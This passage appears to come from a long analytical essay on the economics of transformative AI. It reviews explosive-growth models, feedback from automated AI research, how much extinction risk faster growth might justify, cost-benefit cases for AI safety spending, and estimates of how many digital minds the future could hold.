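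Ideas are also becoming harder to find. The equation already accounts for this with a λ/φ of only 0.32, but the true figure could be lower for the technologies that matter after the AI transition. If λ/φ were 0.1, growth would accelerate only if β exceeded 0.9, so a modest dependence on land or minerals could prevent acceleration. Cheap AI workers could still make the economy much larger without any new ideas, so Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own.

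Electricity, cars and computers all changed the economy without lifting growth per person in the leading countries much above 2% a year. This is a good reason to doubt that any particular new technology will cause explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of those technologies could replace workers in general, so investing in them could not produce more labour.

They rate each of the nine objections they examine as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But they put the chance of explosive growth this century, given AI that can do nearly all human work, at only about 50%, because several modest doubts add up and the models extend far beyond anything economists have observed. They report that Davidson's tentative estimate was 30%.

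### Forecasts and evidence so far

In surveys, economists and businesses forecast much slower growth, but most of these surveys cover only short periods or leave out AI that can replace all workers. In the most comprehensive expert survey Davidson could find in 2021, the mean forecast was that output per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100. Every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average below 5%. The survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI.

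Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 5,000 executives. As Cunningham and colleagues report, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which adds less than 0.3% to output each year. These forecasts are about individual firms using the AI they expect to have soon, so they are good evidence against a boom before 2029 but weak evidence about growth after the AI transition, especially if most of that growth comes when AI takes over the last few tasks.

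In August 2025, the AI evaluation organisation METR published a pilot study of forecasts about AI research rather than GDP. METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

If AI progress does accelerate like this, it will probably be because AI is improving itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI systems are on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests progress could then accelerate radically. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether this feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

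Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must be greater than 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from more efficient algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first at about 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources going into AI research have both been tripling each year. They use 6.5 for the third, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, rise with computing power. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The loop keeps going only if those 4.5 points double research effort again, which requires each point to increase research effort by about 15%, compounded continuously.

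The productivity gain per point seems to be lower for recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% a point.

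The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and the 9% figure would exceed it. More accurate data could reverse the result. The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

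Progress could still slow if research needs more chips for experiments, or if AI quickly makes the easy improvements and then gets stuck. Even a rapid acceleration might be limited to tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all kinds of work. A limited acceleration like this would do little for growth in an economy that also needs builders, nurses and managers.

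They also describe a slower loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips and data. This could accelerate AI progress even where feedback from research alone is too weak to do so. Nobody has good estimates of the loop's strength, and AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with its abilities.

### What the growth rate does to an estimate

Output must eventually reach a ceiling, however fast the economy grows. The hundredfold increase that Erdil and Besiroglu allow for energy and land assumes no gains in efficiency. They also estimate that fundamental physics would allow computers on Earth to run the equivalent of 10¹⁷ human workers, about ten million times the present population. A trillionfold increase in output would probably need resources from space, much greater efficiency, or both.

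If growth stays at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling, the time it takes is ln(ceiling)/ln(1 + growth rate):

| Growth per year | Hundredfold ceiling | Ten-millionfold ceiling | Trillionfold ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 233 years | 814 years | 1,395 years |
| 10% | 48 years | 169 years | 290 years |
| 30% | 18 years | 61 years | 105 years |
| 100% | 7 years | 23 years | 40 years |

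Raising growth from 2% to 30% brings the trillionfold ceiling forward by 1,290 years but doesn't make it any higher. What this is worth depends on how long civilisation lasts. The following comparison counts all the output produced after a successful AI transition, treats value as proportional to output, and assumes that civilisation survives for a fixed time:

| How long civilisation lasts | Total value with 30% growth compared with 2% growth |
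|---|---|
| 1,000 years | about 45,000 times as much |
| 10,000 years | 14% more |
| 1 million years | 0.12% more |

The slow economy doesn't get near the ceiling within 1,000 years. Over a million years, the fast economy gets near it sooner, but both spend nearly all their time there.

Suppose a safety project raises the survival probability by one in ten thousand, in a world where success is followed by a million years of civilisation and failure is worth nothing. If the economy never grows, Vs is 10,000v and the project is worth 1v. With a trillionfold ceiling, Vs is about 10¹⁶v and the project is worth about a trillion v, whether the economy grows by 2% or 30% a year. Someone who thinks explosive growth is absurd can reach almost the same estimate as someone who expects it next decade, if they agree about the ceiling and how long civilisation will last. But if one of them expected a hundredfold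 ceiling instead, that person would value the project at about 100v, ten billion times less than the other.

This comparison assumes that slow growth would continue until the economy reached its ceiling. Davidson thinks stagnation is also quite plausible, because population growth is slowing and each new idea takes more researchers to find. If output would otherwise stall at ten times today's level, AI that raises it to a trillion times today's level multiplies the value of each later century by a hundred billion. In that case, the benefit comes from AI allowing the economy to reach the ceiling at all, and over a million years, growth of 3% a year would be almost as good as 30%.

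The growth rate matters much more on a person-affecting view, because most people alive today will die long before a slowly growing economy reaches any of these ceilings. Over fifty years, output grows 2.7-fold at 2% a year and about 500,000-fold at 30%, although a 500,000-fold increase in spending could not by itself make anyone's life 500,000 times better.

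## How much extra welfare the growth would bring

An extra $5,000 a year matters far more to someone who lives on $5,000 than to someone who spends $500,000. Estimates that treat value as proportional to output don't account for this. If the population stays the same, they imply that people who consume a thousand times as much are a thousand times better off.

Economists represent the effect with a utility function, u(c), which converts what a person consumes in a year into welfare. Two standard choices are

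u = a + ln c

u = a − 1/c

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's average, and a is a constant that reflects how good it is to be alive at all. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar under the first function, called logarithmic utility, and quarters it under the second. The parameter γ measures how steeply this value declines, and equals 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for the second function.

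Twenty-five years of 30% annual growth would multiply consumption by 706. Under logarithmic utility, that adds about 6.6 units of welfare a year, and every further doubling adds 0.7. Under the second function, the first doubling adds half a unit, the whole 706-fold increase adds 0.999, and no increase could add more than 1.

Whether 6.6 units is a lot depends on how much welfare people have already. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works this out from the value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend on safety for each death it expects to prevent. In the United States this is around $10 million. For someone with forty years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Present welfare is then 6 units a year under both functions, which makes a equal to 6 in the first and 7 in the second. A year of life improves by these multiples:

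| Increase in consumption | If welfare is proportional to consumption | a + ln c | a − 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 706-fold | 706 | 2.1 | 1.17 |
| Trillionfold | 1 trillion | 5.6 | 1.17 |

Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of γ from people's actual choices are above 1, which favours something like the second function. But that function fits low incomes badly. With a at 7, welfare falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, so the life of anyone who consumes less would be worse than nothing. Logarithmic utility avoids this problem because its zero point is about $100 a year. Both functions are guesses at very high consumption, since nobody has observed people who consume 706 times as much as Americans do.

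### How much risk faster growth could justify

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, but also brings an annual risk of killing everyone. He tries risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up". Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

growth rate > annual risk × value of a year of life

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6, so a 1% risk costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, and growth of 10% more than compensates. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from buying more. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

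Under logarithmic utility, society should use AI for forty years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by only 57%, having taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, its cost is 12% of consumption from the start, and society shouldn't use AI at all under either utility function.

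The second model has a single risk, which people take once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, it grows by 10% or becomes infinite immediately, and AI might also halve the death rate. These are the highest extinction risks worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
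| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ. With γ at 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, so someone with this utility function has little reason to care how far growth exceeds 10%.

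Longer lives matter much more than higher incomes because extra years don't run into diminishing returns in this model. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year, so each year counts for 2% less than the one before without AI, and 1.5% less with it. That makes the future a third more valuable, enough to justify a 25% risk of losing it even if nobody gets richer.

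If AI reduces mortality, less discounting raises the acceptable risk of extinction above 90%. Much of that increase comes from the model's constant birth rate, which means that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. If the same number of people were born each year instead, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of at most 50%. If AI doesn't reduce mortality, less discounting pushes the acceptable risk towards zero, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more.

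Both models compare using AI with not using it, but society could also wait. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* by adding growth without AI and the chance to improve safety during a pause. He later found a mistake in the code for the pause decisions, and in his corrected version, pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

### What present lives alone would justify spending

A government can justify spending on AI safety without giving any weight to future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that one prominent argument based on the far future would require reducing existential risk even if that demanded extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Democratic governments can't base policy on that argument. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do.

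If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

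How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes in his main case that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and that no amount of spending can remove more than half of this risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With γ at 2 and no weight on future generations, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

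He also ran ten million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of assumptions about how well spending works. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them.

The 15.8% result is hard to reconcile with basic arithmetic. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 a person, but spending a year's GDP to do so costs $85,000 a person. Even the first dollars spent bring only about 40 cents of benefit each. The model seems to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but count ten years of spending as a single year's sacrifice, which would understate the cost about tenfold. If so, the best level of spending in the main case is zero, and the average of 8.1% is also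 too high.

A higher risk would restore the case for very large budgets. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5% and the other assumptions stay the same, spending a year's GDP removes 1.25 percentage points of that risk, a reduction worth $125,000 a person.

The case for smaller budgets is stronger and doesn't depend on the model. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American GDP, as straightforward to justify. That would cost each American about $300, which is worth spending if it lowers their risk of death by three in 100,000. If the risk is 1%, the spending would have to eliminate about 1/330 of it.

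Safety work looks even better on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that spending $1 billion on it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that spending saves an expected 3,400 of the 340 million people in the United States, which the government would value at $34 billion. Worldwide, it saves an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at $12,500 each. By their figures, malaria nets save a life for about $4,000. AI safety therefore easily passes the test that American agencies apply to other safety measures, but a donor who counts only present lives would do better to buy nets, unless safety work reduces risk at least three times as much as Greaves and MacAskill assumed.

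### When faster growth makes safety worth more

Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption society would give up, every year for ever, to remove the risk from AI and keep the growth. They report results only for logarithmic utility. With future welfare discounted by 3% a year, the share rises with the growth rate:

| Growth after a successful transition | To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction | To remove a 1% immediate risk and a 1% risk fifty years later |
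|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 15% |
| 10% | 76% | 17% |
| 20% | 82% | 21% |
| 30% | 87% | 25% |
| 40% | 91% | 29% |

Under logarithmic utility, losing a given percentage of consumption hurts rich and poor people equally. Faster growth therefore makes survival more valuable without making the loss of consumption more painful. An 87% cut in consumption is also less drastic than it sounds, because eight years of 30% growth would bring people back to today's level.

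With γ above 1, the same model implies that society should accept almost no risk. If γ is 1.5, AI brings 30% growth and the discount rate is 3%, Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (One passage says 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Under the same assumptions, society should accept certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth if the extinction comes at least 196 years later. Discounting gives very little weight to people born two centuries from now, which is why most people who estimate the value of the far future don't discount welfare.

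With γ at 2, their limit falls to about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than the 4.9% in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Most of the gap comes from where they put the zero point of welfare. Their results imply that life stops being worth living when consumption falls to about 1/47,000 of today's level, or about a dollar a year for an average American. That would mean we already have 99.998% of the welfare that consumption could ever provide, so there is almost nothing to gain by taking a risk. When Jones sets the zero point using the value of a statistical life, we have 86%. His calibration is based on some evidence, so the 4.9% is more credible.

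Growiec and Prettner also warn that these models use γ both to describe how much people want to even out their consumption over time and to determine how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Economists have estimated γ for individuals, but nobody knows whether the same value is right for decisions that risk everyone's survival.

### Bostrom's case for building superintelligence soon

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist and leaves out digital minds. He assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. Without superintelligence, the average person has about forty years left. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone,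 launching immediately increases life expectancy compared with never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended life by only twenty years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those lives were also twice as good.

Safety still matters when the limit on acceptable risk is 97%. If success brings 1,400 years of life, each percentage point of survival probability adds 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive, compared with less than five months if success left them with 40 years. The assumption of longer lives therefore makes a given reduction in risk 35 times as valuable, even though it also makes a dangerous launch better than no launch.

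Bostrom's later models therefore estimate how long to wait while safety improves. Waiting another year helps if the relative gain in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the annual death rate. Suppose a year of research reduces the risk by a tenth. If the risk falls from 50% to 45%, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. This exceeds the 2.5% annual death rate in his model, so it is worth waiting. If the risk falls from 10% to 9%, the gain is only 1.1%, and it is better to launch. Under most of his assumptions, the best delay is less than ten years. A long wait is unnecessary when safety improves very fast and achieves too little when it improves very slowly.

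He expects safety research to speed up once the final system exists and researchers can test it directly, and then to slow down as they run out of easy improvements. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. In a version with safety tests, developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Longer delays make sense if medicine cures ageing without superintelligence, since people could then wait for a safer system without dying of old age first.

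The best launch date also differs between people, because a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch and someone who is old or seriously ill can't. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours launching earlier. He also lists ways that a pause could backfire, such as moving AI development into secret military programmes or leaving a permanent ban in place.

The death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. It comes from converting forty years of remaining life into a constant yearly risk of death, the same for children as for grandparents. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, waiting a year to reduce the risk from 10% to 9% becomes worthwhile. The launch dates his models produce are probably too early when the risk is moderate, but this doesn't affect the case for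 launching eventually.

Another objection is that nobody knows whether superintelligence would cure ageing, or how soon. If many people died before the treatments arrived, a successful launch would be worth less to them. Like Jones, Bostrom also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of people. Each individual faces the same risk in both cases, but on the total view extinction is far worse. Bostrom notes his earlier finding that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.

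### Richer people, longer lives or more people

On a person-affecting view, an estimator has to decide how long people will live after a successful transition, how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and whether to discount future years. For an average person alive today, with forty years left at present, success would multiply the value of the rest of their life by roughly these amounts if the benefits arrived at once:

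| What success brings | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite consumption, u = a − 1/c | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 706 times the consumption, u = a + ln c | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| A life expectancy of 1,400 years and no extra consumption | 35 | 1.8 |
| A life expectancy of 1,400 years and 706 times the consumption, u = a + ln c | 73 | 3.7 |

Longevity matters far more than wealth if future years are not discounted. At a 3% discount rate, the years after the first century hardly count, and under logarithmic utility a 1,400-year life is worth less than a 706-fold rise in consumption. Growth could still fund the research that extends people's lives, but anyone estimating the benefit has to argue for that separately, because no growth rate implies a cure for ageing.

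On the total view, the value of growth depends mostly on whether the extra output makes people richer or supports more people. In the earlier example of a million-year civilisation, a project that raised the survival probability by one in ten thousand was worth 1v without growth and about a trillion v with a trillionfold rise in output. The higher figure holds under both utility functions if the extra output supports a trillion times as many people who live as well as we do now. If a population of the present size consumes all the extra output, the project is worth 5.6v under logarithmic utility and 1.2v under the other function.

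## How many digital minds there could be

A trillionfold increase in output would probably not lead to a trillion times as many humans, but anyone who can afford more computers and electricity can run more digital minds. The number of digital minds could also grow very quickly. Participants in a survey by Caviola and Saad (2025), *Futures with Digital Minds*, pointed out that training an AI system takes much more computing power than running it, so the developer of the first digital mind could soon run thousands or millions of copies.

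Digital minds might also need far less energy than people. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) scales up from Earth to estimate how many humans the Solar System could support, which works out at about 17 million watts of sunlight per person. Newberry assumes that a digital mind would run on about 20 watts, as a human brain does. At those rates, a population a trillion times today's would need the output of about 400 Suns if everyone were human, but only 0.04% of our Sun's output if everyone were digital.

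### From energy to lives

The number of digital lives depends on how much power is available, how much computation each joule of energy provides, how long the computers run and how much computation a life takes:

lives = (power × operations per joule × running time) / operations per life

For the Solar System, Newberry assumes that 1% of the Sun's output, about 4 × 10²⁴ watts, goes to digital minds. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu used for AI workers, computers as efficient as a brain would perform 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Newberry expects a civilisation that settles the Solar System to last about 2.5 billion years, roughly halfway between a lower bound of a million years and the five billion years that the Sun will keep shining as it does now.

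The best-known calculation for the reachable universe, the stars that spacecraft could reach before cosmic expansion carries them out of range, comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage LessWrong has republished as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. Bostrom imagines surrounding each star with a Dyson sphere, a set of solar collectors that captures most of its light to power computers. He assumes the computers run close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ operations per joule at room temperature. The computers run emulations, detailed simulations of human brains, which each take about 10¹⁸ operations a second.

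| | Solar System | Reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 1 | 10²⁰ |
| Power | 4 × 10²⁴ watts | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts |
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Running time | 2.5 billion years | 30 billion years |
| Total operations | 1.6 × 10⁵⁵ | 10⁸⁵ |
| Operations per 100-year life | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| Lives | 5 × 10³⁰ | 10⁵⁸ |

Newberry rounds the Solar System total to 10³⁰. At ten billion lives a century, that is 10²⁰v, and Bostrom's total is 10⁴⁸v.

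Bostrom calls his figure a lower bound, but its efficiency assumption is very optimistic. It implies that a hundred years of experience would use less than one kilowatt-hour of electricity. The Landauer limit also applies to operations on single bits, whereas people usually estimate an emulation's needs in arithmetic operations, each of which takes thousands of bit operations. Correcting for this would divide the total by at least 1,000. But a civilisation could get more computation out of each joule by waiting for the universe to cool, and reversible computing might avoid the limit altogether.

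### Why published estimates differ

Newberry repeats the calculation for regions of different sizes:

| Region | Digital minds at any one time | Duration in centuries | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²³ | 10⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁴ | 10¹¹ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Reachable universe | 10⁴⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁴ |

Newberry also estimates the number of future lives for an "extremely conservative reader". This reader thinks humanity has no chance of settling other star systems and a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the solar system, and expects a trillionth of future resources to go to digital minds. The paper gives the result as 10²⁸ lives, but its inputs multiply to about 10²³ lives, nearly all of them human.

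That is 31 powers of ten below Newberry's estimate of 10⁵⁴ digital lives for the reachable universe. The number of stars accounts for 21 of them, the longer life of an intergalactic civilisation for three, and the cautious reader's doubts about space settlement and digital minds for the other seven.

Most of the gap between Newberry's 10⁵⁴ lives and Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ comes from how efficiently the computers run. Bostrom assumes about twenty times as much power, but Newberry assumes the computers run for about thirty times as long, so these differences nearly cancel. Each life takes about 20,000 times less energy in Bostrom's calculation. Bostrom also gave a lower bound of 10⁵⁴ subjective years of life in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). That is 10⁵² lives of a hundred years, a million times fewer than the 10⁵⁸ in his book.

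Digital minds add less to these totals than Newberry's figures suggest. Newberry estimates that the Milky Way could support a billion times as many digital minds as humans. But the human figure, 10²⁵, seems to be a mistake, because multiplying the Solar System's 2 × 10¹⁹ people by 10¹¹ stars gives 2 × 10³⁰. With that correction, the same stars could support about 10,000 times as many digital minds as humans at every scale beyond Earth. Most of the size of these totals comes from settling space, and digital minds matter mainly because they make it more plausible that anyone would populate it.

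### Forecasts for the next few decades

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI experts, philosophers and seven professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those that can benefit or be harmed at least roughly as much as a human can. The median participant gave a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

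The survey also asked how quickly numbers would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040:

| Combined welfare capacity of digital minds | Median years after the first one | Mean years, leaving out answers of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 498 |

The median answers imply extremely rapid growth in the number of digital minds, but the mean times are much longer because a few people expected this growth to take centuries or more. One argument for rapid growth was that a trillion minds, each using 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need 10²⁷ operations a second, and that this much effective computing power might already exist when the first digital mind appears. Others expected weak demand, energy shortages or government bans to slow growth.

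Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who take digital minds seriously. The median professional forecaster gave only a 15% chance that digital minds would exist by 2040, while the median AI expert gave 50%. But a larger and more representative survey they cite found that both AI researchers and the American public also gave conscious AI a 50% chance of existing by 2050.

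*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) directly estimates the number of AI systems with traits that make them look like individuals, such as lasting goals, a stable personality and an ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious. In one method, Shiller forecasts demand for each use, from virtual friends to robot workers. In the other, he forecasts the world's supply of AI chips and assumes that a small share of it runs digital minds, each needing about as much computing power as a small language model from 2023.

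| Method | 2030 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, median | 4.8 million | 870 million |
| Demand, 97.5th percentile | 2.3 billion | 63 billion |
| Chips, moderate growth and a 0.01% share | 44 million | 2.2 billion |
| Chips, optimistic growth and a 0.1% share | 510 million | 249 billion |

Shiller concludes that chips probably won't be the main limit on the number of digital minds, because people will run large numbers of them only if smaller numbers can't meet their needs or if extra ones cost almost nothing. In his median forecast, most digital minds are companions and assistants, whose numbers depend on how many humans want them. His average forecast is much higher because it includes unlikely scenarios in which people run huge numbers of digital workers or populate simulations with digital minds.

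The median answers in Caviola and Saad's survey imply that if the first digital mind appears by 2040, digital minds will have the combined welfare capacity of a trillion humans by 2050. That is over ten times Shiller's 97.5th percentile for the number of digital minds that year (91 billion), though the comparison is rough because a digital mind might have a greater capacity for welfare than a person. Shiller mostly extends present trends and doesn't try to model an economy transformed by AI, so his figures are probably too low for a world with explosive growth. Even a trillion minds would be a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10²³ that Newberry thinks the Solar System could support, so neither forecast is good evidence about how large the long-run population will be.

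### Discounting the estimate

The 10³⁰ lives in Newberry's Solar System estimate are worth as much as 10³⁰ human lives only if every mind is conscious, lives as well as we do and counts separately. These invented discounts show what happens if those assumptions fail:

| Assumption | Multiply by | Equivalent human lives |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry's estimate | | 10³⁰ |
| There is an even chance that the minds are conscious | 0.5 | 5 × 10²⁹ |
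| 60% have good lives and 40% have equally bad ones | 0.2 | 10²⁹ |
| A hundred apparent minds count as one | 0.01 | 10²⁷ |
| People create only a millionth as many | 0.000001 | 10²¹ |

After all four discounts, the future is still worth 10¹¹v, or a hundred billion times as much as the present century.

The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will eventually create one. The 73% is probably too low for estimating Vs, because many participants allowed for a catastrophe that would prevent digital minds from existing, and Vs is already conditional on AI not causing one. However, 73% is only the chance that someone creates at least one conscious system, and companies might still do most of their work with AI systems that have no experiences.

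The main argument for digital consciousness is that how a brain works seems to matter more than what it is made of. If surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, the person's behaviour would never change, and it would be strange if their experiences disappeared along the way. Sceptics reply that experience may require living tissue, or that no computation is enough to produce it. Most participants doubted that a system without experiences could have any welfare, although some philosophers think strong desires might be enough. Giving digital consciousness only a 1% chance would lower the estimate from 10³⁰ to 10²⁸, which makes little difference to a number this large.

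The welfare discount matters more because it can make the total negative. If 40% of digital minds had good lives and 60% had equally bad ones, average welfare would be −0.2. Success would then be worse than an empty planet, and raising the survival probability would do harm unless failure were worse still. Survey participants disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives overall, but leaned slightly towards yes. Optimists expected people to design digital minds to be happy, or digital minds to change themselves for the better. Pessimists expected developers to ignore digital minds' welfare, users to mistreat them and training to cause suffering.

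Very good and very bad outcomes are both more plausible for digital minds than for humans. The Cold Takes blog post *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* argues that technology for copying minds and controlling their surroundings could support a lasting dictatorship or permanently protect certain human rights, and that the early years might irreversibly determine which happens. Copying also makes a population's average welfare harder to predict, because it removes much of the variety among individuals. If a company runs a trillion copies of a system that suffers, all of them suffer, so work on how people treat digital minds could be worth as much as work on survival.

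Each mind might also have much more welfare than a person. Caviola and Saad asked participants about "super-beneficiaries", digital minds with more than a thousand times a human's welfare capacity. Most doubted that these minds would account for much of the total in the first ten years, but over longer periods they could offset much of the other discounts.

It is also unclear what counts as one mind. A single AI model on one cluster of chips might act as a hundred people's virtual friends. Shiller counts a hundred minds, because each user deals with a separate character, but someone who thinks the underlying model is the subject of experience would count one. If an exact copy of a life adds no value, running the same happy life a million times is worth no more than running it once. This probably wouldn't affect the total much, because copies stop being identical as soon as they have different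 experiences.

Some digital minds would also spend most of their time switched off. Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for six hours a week, so a billion of them would have as much experience as about 36 million minds running continuously. He also scores each type of system on how fully it has the traits of a mind. Each of five traits gets one to three points, and the total is squared and then divided by 225, the highest possible squared total. A virtual friend gets 14 points, for a score of 0.87. With both adjustments, a billion virtual friends count as about 31 million full-time minds.

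Running digital minds faster does not change the total number of subjective years that the Sun's energy can support. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain lives through a thousand years in one calendar year, but it also uses about a thousand times as much computation. Speed affects total welfare only if welfare depends on calendar time, in which case the fast mind uses a thousand times as much energy for the same benefit.

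### Whether anyone would create so many

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad objects that estimates like these confuse how many lives a region could support with how many it is likely to have. Earth could already feed far more than eight billion people, but birth rates have fallen well below replacement in most developed countries. Demographers are fairly confident that the world's population will stop growing by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then begin to shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if women eventually have 1.66 children on average, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

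That is at most 3v. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 of AI safety spending has a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting a catastrophe. On that estimate, the spending would save 0.02 to 0.03 future lives, about as many lives as $100 spent on malaria nets. Thorstad notes that if the population would otherwise be this small, increasing it could be far more important than preventing extinction.

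He considers two reasons birth rates might recover. Groups that have many children could make up a growing share of the population, but birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. Technology could make raising children easier, but washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours didn't stop the decline.

Thorstad also thinks that humans would spread through space more slowly than optimists assume. He takes a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light, and assumes that settlers spend a thousand years filling each new planet before they have any reason to move on. This assumption makes spending on global health 500 times better than spending on existential risk, at the level of extinction risk where the two were equally valuable before.

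These arguments are strong for humans but much weaker for digital minds, which Thorstad leaves out of his calculations. A company with enough hardware can copy its digital workers in an afternoon, and a population growing this quickly could fill a planet in less than a thousand years. Thorstad accepts that digital minds programmed to value expansion may be far more likely than humans to approach their maximum numbers. He adds that people who value large digital populations might therefore want to prioritize the safety of digital minds over the welfare of future humans, but he leaves readers to judge that implication.

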